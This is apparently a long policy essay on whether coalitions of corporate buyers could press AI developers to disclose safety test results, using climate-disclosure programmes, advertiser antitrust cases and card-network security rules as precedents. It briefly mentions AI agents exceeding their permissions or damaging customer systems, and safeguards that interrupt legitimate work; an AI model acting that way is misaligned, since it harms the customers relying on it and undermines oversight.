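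Whichever company leads, a few developers hold most of the market, so buyers know whom to approach but have nowhere obvious to go if all of them refuse. Cheaper open-weight models, which customers can run themselves or through another provider, offer an alternative on price. They are a weaker alternative for a bank that wants safety evidence, unless their makers or outside testers can supply it. Buyers' threat to leave becomes much more believable once one leading developer agrees to disclose and customers start moving to it from the others.

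### What buyers say they want

In a 2024 Menlo survey, companies most often cited security and safety as their reason for changing models (46%), followed by price (44%) and performance (42%) (quoted in Willison, 2024). The differences are small, and the top category combines two concerns. A company worried about leaked customer records would have chosen the same answer as one worried about deceptive agents.

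By mid-2025, Menlo's survey of 150 technical leaders had found that performance determined which vendor companies chose (BigDATAwire, 2025). Spending also suggests that few of Anthropic's customers wait long for safety evidence before adopting a new model. More than 80% of the company's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Some of that is existing customers upgrading, so it doesn't show why they chose Anthropic.

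Some customers want fewer safety measures. When Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in September 2026, Anthropic advertised that safeguards would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, while OpenAI warned that its safeguards might pause or stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described Anthropic's message as the more commercially friendly. Fewer mistaken interruptions can be an improvement, but a company probably wouldn't advertise the reduction unless customers had found the interruptions annoying.

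Even when buyers are advised to demand proof, the proof may have nothing to do with dangerous behaviour. Sweeney tells buyers to seek evidence that an AI product does what the vendor promised, and caps on renewal prices. She also tells them to settle who is accountable when an agent acts, which is closer to safety, but she doesn't ask for the developer's test results.

For most kinds of safety evidence, the chance that a developer's refusal to disclose drives customers away is probably closer to 5% than to 50%. It should be higher for evidence about agents that could damage the customer's own systems.

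### Margins when capacity is scarce

Anthropic seems to earn a high margin on its sales. Kahn puts the cost of the tokens it served to customers in the first half of 2026 at $2.4 billion, against revenue of $16.28 billion. If that covers most of the cost of serving them, the margin was about 85%. At that margin, the losses in the invented example would be 70% larger.

But computing capacity has been tight. Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing power in the third quarter at higher prices than usual, and Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed this for most of the fall in its margin. A company in that position can give a departing customer's capacity to someone else or buy less of the expensive short-term capacity, so the departure hurts it less than the customer might hope.

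The shortage of computing power could become a surplus, and buyers will have the most influence when developers have capacity they can't sell. By November, Anthropic had taken on about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, with $69.8 billion due in the year after September. If demand weakened, it would still have to pay for much of that capacity, so almost every dollar of lost revenue would be lost profit. In the invented example, a 5% chance of losing the coalition would then have an expected cost of $100 million, ten times as much as in a shortage.

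### What disclosure costs a developer

A published test result can become evidence in court. If a developer reports that its model sometimes takes destructive actions, and the model later damages a customer's systems, the customer's lawyers can argue that the developer knew of the risk. The damages could be very large. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

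Disclosure can also help competitors, for instance by revealing how a developer trains a model or builds its safeguards. Moreira Tomei and colleagues think companies can manage this by describing their processes without giving away the technical details, as drug companies do. The comparison is only partly reassuring. A patent gives a drug company a temporary monopoly in return for publishing its invention, and regulators require many of its trial disclosures. A developer that publishes a safety test gets no such monopoly, and in most cases the law doesn't require it to publish.

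The danger of misuse is harder to reduce. A detailed account of how testers got past a biological safeguard would be useful to an attacker, and the developer can't take it back once it's published. Giving the details to an assessor who publishes only a conclusion would avoid most of this danger and much of the risk from competitors.

Disclosing bad findings may also drive customers away. A developer that looks harder for problems will have more of them to report, and could appear worse than a competitor that never looked. A dispute with one customer can also affect sales to others. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, the department designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or ask for extra contractual protections. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic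 IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the prospectus also warns of "political backlash" over the company's stance on safety.

The prospectus also shows how the risk of lawsuits can prompt disclosure. Securities law exposes a company to lawsuits if it hides important risks from investors, and Anthropic wrote 69,800 words about the risks to them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it wrote little about the risks to everyone else. But some of what it told investors matters to other people too, such as its estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms had supplied 5–7% of its revenue over nine months.

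### Does a reputation for safety sell?

Disclosure might gain a developer customers, and the developer should add the profit from them to the losses it avoids. In the invented example, a developer with disclosure costs of $75 million would refuse a coalition that had a 5% chance of leaving, but would agree if disclosure also brought in more than $25 million of profit from other customers.

There is some evidence that a reputation for safety helps developers win customers. Anthropic has made safety central to its public image while building a very large enterprise business, and OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as the most aligned model in the world. Neither fact shows how many customers bought a model because of its safety. Anthropic's models were also popular for writing software, which could explain much of its growth.

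Critics doubt that the reputation will last under pressure. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. Mowshowitz, who is more sympathetic to the company, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, so that the company sounds more like a normal business.

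A developer that wants a reputation for safety also has more reason to disclose good results than bad ones. It can advertise a test in which its model never exceeded its authority, but it gains little by publishing one in which the model exceeded it half the time. Buyers who want the unflattering results too would need to specify the tests before the developer runs them.

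## How buyers can act together, and what stops them

A bank that won't buy an AI agent until the developer runs a safety test has to do without the agent while it waits, and its competitors may already be using one. If the developer gives in and publishes the results, those competitors can read them the same day without having waited. Economists call this free-riding, and it gives every buyer a reason to leave the waiting to others. The developer probably wouldn't give in to one bank anyway, because a single bank supplies so little of its revenue.

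### A pledge that binds only in numbers

Some invented numbers show how a coalition could help. Suppose published evidence is worth $1 million to each buyer, and a buyer that holds out loses $3 million if the developer refuses. If the developer gives in with probability p, the buyer's expected gain is

p × $1 million − (1 − p) × $3 million

which is positive only when p is above 75%. A lone buyer with a 5% chance of success should expect to lose $2.8 million.

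Buyers could instead sign a conditional pledge, a promise to hold out that takes effect only once enough others have made it. Suppose the pledge takes effect at 40 signatures, which would cut the chance of refusal to 20%. Signing early then carries no risk unless enough others sign too. The 40th buyer to sign has an expected gain of 0.8 × $1 million − 0.2 × $3 million, or $0.2 million. If that buyer doesn't sign, nobody holds out and the buyer gains nothing.

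But a buyer does better still by staying out while 40 others sign, because it then has an 80% chance of getting the evidence and no risk of losing $3 million.

| Other buyers who sign | Expected gain from signing | Expected gain from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 38 or fewer | $0 | $0 |
| Exactly 39 | $0.2 million | $0 |
| 40 or more | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |

A buyer that doesn't know how many others will sign could gain $0.2 million by signing if its signature is decisive, or lose $0.6 million if it is unnecessary. Signing pays only if the first outcome is more than three times as likely as the second.

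Organisers could improve those odds by publishing a running total and closing the list at 40, so that the last few buyers know the pledge depends on them. They could also reserve a benefit for members, such as a say in which tests an assessor runs.

Lowering the cost of holding out would also help. Members might keep their existing agents and postpone only new purchases. If the developer's refusal then cost each member $1 million, a decisive buyer would expect to gain $0.6 million by signing, and an unnecessary one would expect to lose only $0.2 million. But the developer would also lose less revenue, so more buyers would have to join to bring the chance of refusal down to 20%.

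Members can also break the pledge. Once a developer has refused, each member can limit its losses by quietly buying anyway, and a developer that expects this has less reason to give in. A serious pledge therefore needs a penalty, such as a deposit that defectors forfeit. Organizers should also measure support by how much members spend rather than how many sign, because one very large customer matters more to a developer than dozens of average ones.

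### What suppliers did when customers asked together

The closest quantitative evidence comes from climate reporting. CDP, a non-profit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, runs a programme in which large buyers ask their suppliers environmental questions through one platform. Each buyer decides for itself how to treat a supplier that doesn't answer. Joining costs a buyer far less than delaying a purchase, so free-riding is less of a problem.

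Jira and Toffel (2013), in *Engaging Supply Chains in Climate Change*, used data from this programme, which then covered thousands of suppliers in 49 countries. They tested which characteristics of buyers and suppliers were associated with willingness to answer. Suppliers were more likely to share information when more buyers asked and when those buyers seemed committed to using the answers. Suppliers in profitable industries, and in countries that regulated greenhouse gases, were also more willing. The same factors influenced how complete the answers were and whether suppliers would make them public.

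These results support the idea of a buyer coalition and suggest that it should announce in advance how its members will use the evidence. They are weaker than experimental results because nobody assigned the requests at random. A supplier that many customers approach may differ from one that few approach, and might have answered even if fewer had asked.

The response rate rose as the programme grew. According to CDP (2019), 19 purchasers approached 2,318 suppliers in 2008, and 27% of them responded. In 2019, 125 purchasers sent more than 13,000 requests, and almost 7,000 companies responded. But climate reporting also became more common for many other reasons over those eleven years.

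Later research looked at which suppliers give in to pressure. *How institutional pressures and managerial incentives elicit carbon transparency* (2020) covered 835 suppliers in 41 countries between 2013 and 2015. Suppliers that gave employees incentives to work on climate change responded more to shared norms, while the others responded more to coercion and to the example of their peers. If AI developers behave similarly, the threat of lost business would matter most to those with the weakest internal commitment to safety.

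Customers in the CDP programme rarely dropped suppliers that did not respond to disclosure requests. Bonetti, En, Kadach and Ormazabal found that suppliers complied with 52% of requests, according to IESE Insight's summary of their working paper, *How voluntary disclosures can make supply chains more sustainable*. After a request, the probability that a customer would drop an unresponsive supplier rose by only 1.4%. After disclosing, suppliers cut their emissions by about 2.5%. Deng (2025), in *The Effect of Customer Demand for Carbon Disclosures Along Supply Chains*, also found that suppliers' direct emissions fell after their customers joined the programme, especially where the customers had stronger incentives to monitor them.

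So a coalition can get answers from at least some suppliers without a strong threat. Frontier developers are probably harder to persuade. Many of the suppliers in the programme have competitors that could easily replace them, whereas a bank that rules out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has few alternatives.

Pressure can also produce superficial compliance. *Deep and Shallow Decarbonization in Supply Chains* (Beck and Pedraza, 2026) compares about 11,000 suppliers whose customers had obtained outside approval for their own climate targets with about 13,000 suppliers that had no such customers. High-emission suppliers cut their emissions relative to revenue. Low-emission suppliers made no further cuts and instead bought more carbon credits, disproportionately from projects with low quality ratings. Beck and Pedraza conclude that suppliers made real changes where these were cheap and customers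 watched closely. An AI developer might likewise offer whatever evidence is easiest for it to produce, such as another security certificate, unless the coalition had specified the test.

Joint requests also help suppliers. CDP's *Streamline Your Disclosure Requests* states that one supplier receives nearly 150 requests through the platform and can answer them all there. The same page reports over 270 purchasers, while an earlier CDP report on 2023 disclosures counted more than 340. The two figures may not be comparable, but they suggest that even an established coalition can lose members.

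### When a coalition becomes a boycott

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It covers buyers as well as sellers, and buyers' legal risk depends on what they agree to do.

Buyers could write a common standard for what a good disclosure contains and let each buyer decide whether to buy from a developer that falls short. They could share information, which is legally safer when it concerns a model's behaviour than when it reveals the prices they pay or plan to offer. They could also agree not to buy from a developer until it discloses. Lawyers call this a group boycott, and the conditional pledge is a clear example.

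Advertisers have already faced a lawsuit over alleged coordination. In 2019 the World Federation of Advertisers launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to develop common standards for keeping advertisements away from harmful online content. X, formerly Twitter, sued in August 2024, alleging that advertisers had acted through GARM to withhold billions of dollars from the platform because they disagreed with its content moderation (Sriram, 2026, *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*). Two days later, GARM announced that it would halt its activities because it couldn't afford to fight the case (Webster, 2024, *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*).

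X argued that GARM's rules required members to agree in advance to act together, according to MLex's *X Corp. says advertisers can't dodge US group boycott claims* (2025). A conditional pledge would require the same kind of agreement, which helps limit free-riding but also creates the greatest legal risk.

The advertisers won the first round in March 2026, when Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case because X had not shown that an antitrust violation had harmed it, even if it had lost revenue or cut its prices (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform*, 2026). She also considered whether the alleged conspiracy was meant to benefit rival social media companies. MLex's *X Corp. sees US antitrust claims against advertisers dismissed* (2026) reports that she found X had not shown the advertisers' conduct let those rivals corner the market. On that reasoning, an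 AI developer would have a weak case against a buyer coalition if all it could show was lost sales.

X has appealed the dismissal to the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The federation settled with X in July and promised not to revive GARM or create anything similar, but the individual advertisers are still in the dispute. MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026) reported in August that the Justice Department had sided with X against ten of them. Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands have asked the court to uphold the dismissal, arguing that X sued only because it lost customers to competitors after Elon Musk bought the company (Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*).

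In the appeal, Yun (2026) argues in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant* that when members of a trade association jointly negotiate for better terms, the harm falls directly on the company they negotiate with. If the court agrees, a developer could sue a buyer coalition without showing that any rival developer was involved.

The American Antitrust Institute supports neither side and takes no position on whether the alleged boycott harmed competition. It argues that X's lost sales are the right kind of injury for an antitrust suit, because X alleges that the advertisers had collective monopsony power, the buyers' equivalent of a monopoly. A coalition of AI buyers could face the same allegation, because it needs a large share of a developer's revenue to have any influence.

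Regulators may challenge even a common standard. In April 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and eight states accused the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of colluding with their main competitors on a "Brand Safety Floor". Websites that fell below it risked losing all their advertising revenue. The FTC and the states argued that the shared floor shielded the agencies from their usual competition to offer clients the best brand-safety tools. The agencies settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu*.

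The FTC has reached a similar settlement with Havas, so all six of the largest agencies are now subject to orders over the alleged collusion. The Havas order forbids agreements that set common brand-safety standards or restrict advertising based on "biased and politically motivated ...". Because the agencies settled, the courts never had to decide whether the shared brand-safety floor was illegal.

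Banks face less antitrust risk than the agencies because they don't compete to sell AI vetting. Consultancies and auditors do, so they would take a bigger risk by agreeing on a common minimum standard. A coalition also can't assume it is safe because its members never discussed prices. In a separate case about news organisations, the Justice Department argued that the Sherman Act protects "all forms of competition, including competition in information quality" (Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Backs RFK Jr.’s Anti-Vaccine Group Case Against News Outlets* (2025)).

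CDP itself has come under investigation, although its programme relies on requests. In July 2025, Florida subpoenaed it to find out whether it had broken consumer protection or antitrust laws by coercing companies into disclosing proprietary data (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Investigation into Climate Cartel*). Florida also subpoenaed the Science Based Targets initiative, which approved the climate targets in Beck and Pedraza's study. In August, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the initiative with their concerns. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2025) warned that enforcement could affect companies that consider environmental goals when choosing suppliers.

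An investigation costs money and may scare members away, even though it doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. The coalition might have a free-speech defence, but the Cato Institute considers it unsettled how far the First Amendment limits government efforts to crush partly ideological advertising boycotts. That defence would probably be weaker for a bank that wants test results for ordinary commercial reasons.

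### Designs that lower the legal risk

The safest coalition would agree on what to ask for and let each member make its own purchasing decisions. The risk levels below are inferences from the advertising cases and could change if those cases are decided differently on appeal.

| Design | What buyers settle together | What each buyer decides alone | Legal risk | Pressure on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
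| Public list of questions | The wording | Whether to ask, and how to treat a refusal | Lowest | Weak unless many buyers use it |
| Shared test run by an outside assessor | The test and the assessor | How much the result matters | Low | Moderate, if the developer gives access |
| Separate purchase conditions | Nothing | Its own floor | Low, if the decisions are truly independent | Grows with each buyer that adopts one |
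| Common floor | Which developers are eligible | Which eligible developer to choose | High | Strong |
| Conditional pledge | A refusal to buy, and when it starts | Whether to sign | Highest | Strongest |

Buyers take less legal risk when they set purchase conditions separately, because similar behaviour doesn't by itself prove an agreement. A bank can publish its own policy, and other banks can read it and adopt something similar. But if the bank promises to withhold purchases on condition that 39 other banks do the same, the policy starts to look like an offer to form a boycott.

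Under any of these designs, the coalition should keep prices, discounts and renewal dates out of its discussions, ask every developer the same questions, and explain how each answer bears on a buyer's own risks. That is easy to explain for a question about how often an agent exceeds its permissions, but a question about a model's political views would invite comparison with GARM. The coalition could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it would challenge the plan. Because the department is backing X, a cautious coalition might want that answer before recruiting anyone.

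A buyers' coalition also needs enough money to defend itself in court. GARM closed about nineteen months before the judge dismissed X's case, so the ruling came too late to save it. A new coalition could raise a legal fund from its members or work through an established trade association that can afford a long lawsuit.

The safer designs lack the pledge's protection against free-riding. A bank deciding alone will insist on evidence only if the evidence is worth the trouble to that bank. A coalition using one of these designs would therefore probably do better to ask about agents that could damage its members' own systems than about biological weapons.

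### Groups that already exist

Several existing groups resemble a buyers' coalition but have different members or aims. The Coalition for Secure AI, for example, includes Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is mainly a suppliers' group. ITPro's *Transparency is “vital” in big tech’s new coalition on AI safety* describes the coalition's plans to improve security in the AI supply chain, help security staff, and write a taxonomy of AI risks with a checklist and scorecard. Peter Wood, a technology executive quoted in the article, worries that the coalition's guidelines could favour the companies that write them over the public.

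Buyers could still use the checklist, and developers would find it hard to object to questions they had helped to write. But buyers shouldn't let the group decide which evidence is sufficient, because its members include the companies that would have to produce the evidence.

Buyers have organised for other purposes. Banks use shared assessment services to vet vendors, and the GovAI Coalition brings together public agencies that question AI suppliers. The closest private precedent is a group of customers who helped Anthropic redesign its data-retention policy to protect their own data. The same customers could ask for evidence about how often Anthropic's agents exceed their permissions, since that risk also affects them directly.

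## Card networks: security rules backed by access and fines

American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa require every business that handles their card data to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). A shop that can't take their cards will struggle to stay open, so the networks have much more leverage than most buyer coalitions, which can do little when a supplier refuses a request. This isn't procurement, because the networks sell a service to shops instead of buying from them, but it shows that a few companies can impose a shared standard on everyone else when they have enough commercial power.

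### How a rule travels from Visa to a shop

When a customer pays a merchant by card, the merchant's bank, known as the acquirer, sends the payment through the network to the bank that issued the card. Visa's rules apply to the banks. Each acquirer must make sure that its merchants comply with PCI DSS, according to Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*. The merchant takes on the duty to comply through its contract with the acquirer, which works like a flow-down clause.

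The five networks jointly own the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard and approves the assessors. The Council can't fine anyone, because each network handles its own enforcement. The standard has twelve main requirements, such as encrypting card numbers when they cross the internet, limiting who can see them and testing security regularly. Merchants must never store data from a card's magnetic stripe after a payment goes through, since a thief could use it to copy the card.

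*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) explains how merchants prove that they comply. All of them fill in a self-assessment questionnaire and pass regular remote scans by an approved company. Merchants with more than six million transactions a year, and some with between one and six million, also need an on-site audit, in which an assessor inspects systems and interviews staff. Most merchants are too small to need an audit, so the evidence about them consists of their own answers and automated scans.

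If a merchant breaks the security rules, Visa fines the acquirer, which can recover the money from the merchant if their contract allows it. The retailer Genesco announced in December 2010 that hackers had got into its network. Visa fined Genesco's two acquirers $5,000 each for non-compliance and later charged them $13.3 million in connection with the breach, according to Digital Transactions, a payments trade publication. The acquirers had indemnity agreements with Genesco and made it pay, Out-Law News (2013) reported. Genesco sued Visa, saying it had never found forensic evidence that the hackers took any card data.

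### Five programmes become one standard

Each network originally had its own security rules, and merchants complained about having to satisfy several sets. The networks combined their rules in early 2005 and founded the PCI Security Standards Council in September 2006. The Council's founding announcement, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006), promised common audit procedures and a single list of assessors that all five networks would recognise.

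The networks enforced the standard separately. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, questioned the arrangement within two weeks because each network would still have to enforce the standard in its own way (ATM Marketplace's *PCI security council draws fire* (2006)). By late 2007 Visa was fining acquirers every month, while Mastercard had announced no fines, according to Business Travel News' *Merchants Accept Data Rules*.

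The legally safer designs for an AI buyer coalition divide the work in a similar way to the card networks. The networks' experience suggests that one member may end up doing most of the enforcing, because a merchant that improved its security to satisfy Visa also protected Mastercard's cardholders, at no cost to Mastercard.

Merchants had a say in the standard but little control over it. More than 500 organisations could comment on drafts, and an advisory board included Walmart and PayPal. Michael Jones, the chief information officer of the craft chain Michaels, nevertheless complained to Congress in March 2009 that the card companies and banks kept all the power (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?*, 2010). Michaels had asked for three years to send encrypted card numbers to its bank, but the financial institutions still wouldn't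 accept them. One reply was that the change would cost too much. Jones had an interest in shifting costs to the banks, but his example shows how organisations that write a standard can leave out improvements they would have to pay for.

### Visa pays, then fines

By the end of 2006, most large American merchants hadn't shown that they complied with PCI. Visa had collected $3.4 million in PCI fines in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006, but only after breaches, according to Computerwoche's *Visa USA adds financial component to security program*. In December 2006, Visa announced a Compliance Acceleration Program for the acquirers of its 1,200 largest merchants, which handled about two-thirds of its American transactions.

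Digital Transactions' *Visa Announces PCI Compliance Carrots to Go Along With Sticks* describes the terms. Visa set aside up to $20 million to reward acquirers for each merchant that proved its compliance by 31 August 2007, with larger payments for proof by 31 March. Merchants that had suffered a breach did not qualify. Acquirers also faced monthly fines, which Visa eventually set at $25,000 for each large merchant that missed a 30 September deadline and $5,000 for each mid-sized merchant that missed a 31 December deadline. From October, transactions at non-compliant merchants would no longer qualify for the reduced fees that some of the biggest merchants received.

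| Visa's figure in | Large merchants that had proved compliance | Mid-sized merchants |
|---|---|---|
| May 2006 | 18% | not given |
| December 2006 | 36% | 15% |
| July 2007 | 40% | 33% |
| October 2007 | 65% | 43% |
| January 2008 | 77% | 62% |

The July figures and the May 2006 figure come from Schuman (2007), *Retailers Not Exactly Where Visa Wants Them to Be*, and the later figures come from eWeek's *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing*. The figures are less comparable than they appear in the table, because Visa counted 230 large merchants in 2006 and 327 by the following summer (Digital Transactions' *Visa Starts to Put Small Merchants Under Its PCI Microscope*).

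Visa credited its mix of rewards, education and fines for the increase in compliance. In its January 2008 announcement, carried by the trade site insideARM, Visa measured the increase from about 12% in March 2006. But compliance had already tripled to 36% in the nine months before Visa announced the programme. It rose by roughly 2.7 percentage points a month in that period and by about 3.4 a month over the following year, so the programme can't explain the whole increase.

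The timing is better evidence that the fines mattered. Large merchants' compliance rose by 25 percentage points in the three months before their deadline at the end of September 2007, while mid-sized merchants' compliance rose by 10. In the next three months, as the mid-sized merchants' deadline approached, their compliance rose by 19 points and large merchants' by 12. Both groups faced the higher fees from October, so the fees don't explain why their compliance rose fastest at different times. But the large merchants had a head start. By June, half of them were already fixing faults that an assessor had found, compared with fewer than 30% of the mid-sized merchants.

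The rewards had less visible effect. The share of large merchants that complied was 36% in December and 35% in May, after the deadline for the larger payments had passed. The number of compliant merchants may still have grown, because Visa was counting more merchants by May.

### Why the threat worked even after Visa softened it

In August 2007, with the first deadline weeks away and most large merchants still non-compliant, Visa reduced the fee penalty. Merchants had expected to lose their discounted rates altogether, but they would now move up only one price tier, according to Digital Transactions' *Visa Sets Interchange Penalty Under PCI*. A merchant could also get back up to three months of the extra fees if an executive certified that it had done its best and it then complied within a year. Visa still needed the non-compliant merchants to accept its cards, and Schuman (2007), in *Visa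 Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats*, thought it had backed off because they would have strength in numbers.

The fines were small for companies of this size. A large merchant that never complied would cost its acquirer $300,000 a year in fines, while the hearing's chairwoman said compliance could cost the largest merchants as much as $18 million a year. A merchant that compared only those two amounts would have paid the fine rather than comply.

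The fees could have mattered more than the fines. As an invented example, suppose a retailer took $2 billion a year on Visa cards and a one-tier increase raised its fees by 0.05% of those sales. It would pay an extra $1 million a year, over three times the fine. Merchants also saw how much a breach could cost. TJX, the owner of T.J. Maxx, disclosed in January 2007 that hackers had reached the data of nearly 46 million card accounts, and by August the breach had cost it $130 million after tax. Some merchants probably improved their security to avoid such losses and would have done so without Visa's deadline.

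On top of these costs, merchants risked losing access to the network. Jones told the hearing that a retailer like Michaels couldn't survive without taking Visa, and that Michaels had spent tens of millions of dollars on compliance. In terms of the disclosure condition for AI developers, the merchant had nearly all its revenue at stake. Expulsion was rare, but Visa and American Express dropped the payment processor CardSystems after the theft of 40 million card numbers in 2005, when it emerged that the company had kept data it was supposed to delete.

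### Passing once a year

The share of large merchants that Visa counted as compliant kept rising, to about 90% by 2009 and later to 97%. The telecommunications company Verizon, whose consulting arm studies PCI assessments around the world, reports far lower figures. Its *2024 Payment Security Report* covers nine years, four of which appear below.

| Year | Organisations with every control in place | Average share of controls missing |
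|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The two series can both be right because they measure different things. Visa counted American merchants that had passed their latest annual assessment, as reported by their acquirers. Verizon looked at organisations in several industries and countries during an interim check, some months before their next assessment was due, and nearly all of them had passed before. A company could therefore count as compliant in Visa's figures every year while failing every one of Verizon's interim checks.

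Verizon's main measure is also strict, since one missing control is enough to fail. Between 2019 and 2023 the share of fully compliant organisations fell by half, but the average share of missing controls also fell. Most organisations had nearly everything in place and let something lapse. In 2023 they did worst on the requirement to test their security regularly, which only 47.6% met in full, even though regular tests would help them find their other lapses.

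The drop to 14.3% may be partly temporary, since Verizon thinks the work of moving to a new version of the standard contributed to it. Chance could also explain some of the drop, because the samples seem to have been small. The report's overall percentages all correspond to whole numbers of organisations out of 34 for 2022 and out of 63 for 2023, which would mean that full compliance went from 11 of 34 organisations to 9 of 63.

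Despite these weaknesses, the figures show that a yearly certificate reveals little about the months between assessments. An earlier Verizon report, quoted by Digital Transactions, said a pass proves that a company could "demonstrate compliance at that moment" for the systems the assessor checked.

### Who vouches for the merchant

Acquirers report their merchants' compliance to Visa and pay the fines if the merchants fall short, which gives them a reason to report that merchants comply. The Merchant Acquirers' Committee, a trade association, surveyed its members some time after the 2013 Target breach and found that 67% of large merchants and 69% of mid-sized ones were compliant, according to Digital Transactions' *A New Study Says More Than 30% of Big Merchants Are Not PCI-Compliant*. Visa's figures were 97% and 88%.

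Branden Williams, the consultant who ran the survey, attributed much of the gap to over-reporting. Some acquirers wanted to avoid fines, while others passed merchants that had missed a few of the 200-odd rules but seemed secure overall. Differences in timing may also explain some of the gap. The survey had only 25 usable responses out of 100, so 67% is a rough estimate. But it comes from the acquirers themselves, who had little reason to make their own merchants look worse.

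The scanning companies also have a conflict of interest, because the merchant pays them and wants to pass. Rahaman and colleagues tested six scanning services by building an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a remote scan should have been able to detect. All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. None of the approved vendors noticed that an attacker could insert commands into the shop's database. Some found a flaw that should have caused automatic failure but still issued the certificate.

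The team then checked 1,203 real shopping sites with its own, less intrusive scanner and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. Neither experiment covered on-site audits, so the results are more informative about small merchants than large ones. Auditors of AI developers could face the same pressure to please a paying client.

Full audits have not prevented embarrassing failures. The grocery chain Hannaford received its certificate on 28 February 2008, one day after it learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network. Target was officially compliant when it lost 40 million card numbers in 2013.

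Visa and the Council defended the standard at the 2009 hearing by saying they knew of no organisation that had been fully compliant when it was breached. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, because in the four years in the table above, between 45% and 86% of organisations fell short of full compliance at an ordinary interim check. Investigators would therefore find gaps at many breached companies even if the standard gave no protection. Investigators also look harder after a breach, and Visa may waive its charges if they find no sign of non-compliance, so the finding affects who pays.

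It's hard to say how much safer the standard has made card data. Jones thought the data was safer in 2009 than before PCI DSS existed, but would probably have become safer without the standard.

### Would heavier penalties help?

The large payments came after breaches. Fortune's *Target reaches $67 million agreement with Visa over data breach* (2015) reported that Target agreed to reimburse Visa's card issuers up to $67 million. Almost all of the money Visa took from Genesco's banks was also for the breach. A certified merchant still had to pay if its security had been poor, which gave it a reason to secure its systems as well as get the certificate. Payments this large seem to have been rare, though. In the acquirers' survey, only two respondents reported a fine after a breach, and the average was $18,500.

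Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, argue that the standard is weakly enforced. They estimate that 32% of organisations comply with it, compared with 92% for HIPAA (the US health data law), 87% for the GDPR (the EU privacy law) and 70% for NIS2 (an EU cybersecurity directive). They also calculate that the highest reported PCI penalty, $100,000 a month, would cost a company the size of Meta less than 0.001% of its revenue.

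The comparison doesn't support the conclusion, because only the 32% measures compliance directly. It is Verizon's figure for 2022. The estimates for HIPAA and the GDPR come from counting penalties, using the formula

compliance rate = 1 − (penalties ÷ organisations) × 10,000

To estimate HIPAA compliance in 2022, Park and Hastings divide 22 penalties by about 2.5 to 3 million organisations, multiply by 10,000, and subtract the result from 100%, which gives 91% to 93%. Weaker enforcement raises this estimate, and a regulator that never punished anyone would score 100%. The multiplier is also arbitrary. If it were 100,000, estimated compliance would fall to between 12% and 27% for HIPAA and below zero for the GDPR. The 70% for NIS2 is a forecast of how many EU countries would write the directive into national law, which has little to do with whether companies follow it.

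Park and Hastings make a stronger point about acquirers. A bank that punishes a merchant may lose it as a customer, so they recommend an independent monitor and public disclosure of who complies. They prefer publicity to larger fines because larger fines might lead some merchants to stop accepting cards.

### What the networks never asked for

PCI DSS changed what merchants did far more than what they disclosed. A merchant's compliance report went to its acquiring bank, and customers could not read it. Visa published overall percentages, but Litan said in 2007 that the other networks released nothing. Some of Visa's figures were unverified statements from merchants. Visa announced that 96% of large and mid-sized merchants had confirmed they did not store forbidden card data, but Schuman pointed out that a manager filling in the form might not know where all the copies were.

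Visa made an exception for service providers, the companies that process payments for merchants. It publishes a list of those that have proved their compliance, and told the 2009 hearing that the list was the "principal incentive" for the 80% of American providers that had done so. After breaches at Heartland Payment Systems and RBS WorldPay, Visa removed both from the list until they could prove their compliance again. It did not penalise merchants that kept using them, so it could punish the two processors publicly without interrupting payments.

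### Could cloud platforms do the same for AI?

Many frontier developers reach customers through cloud platforms, much as shops reach cardholders through the card networks. Amazon and Google, for instance, handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales. A platform could refuse to offer a model until its developer published certain test results, or take a smaller commission from developers that did. Publishing existing results would cost a developer much less than a retailer spent rebuilding its payment systems.

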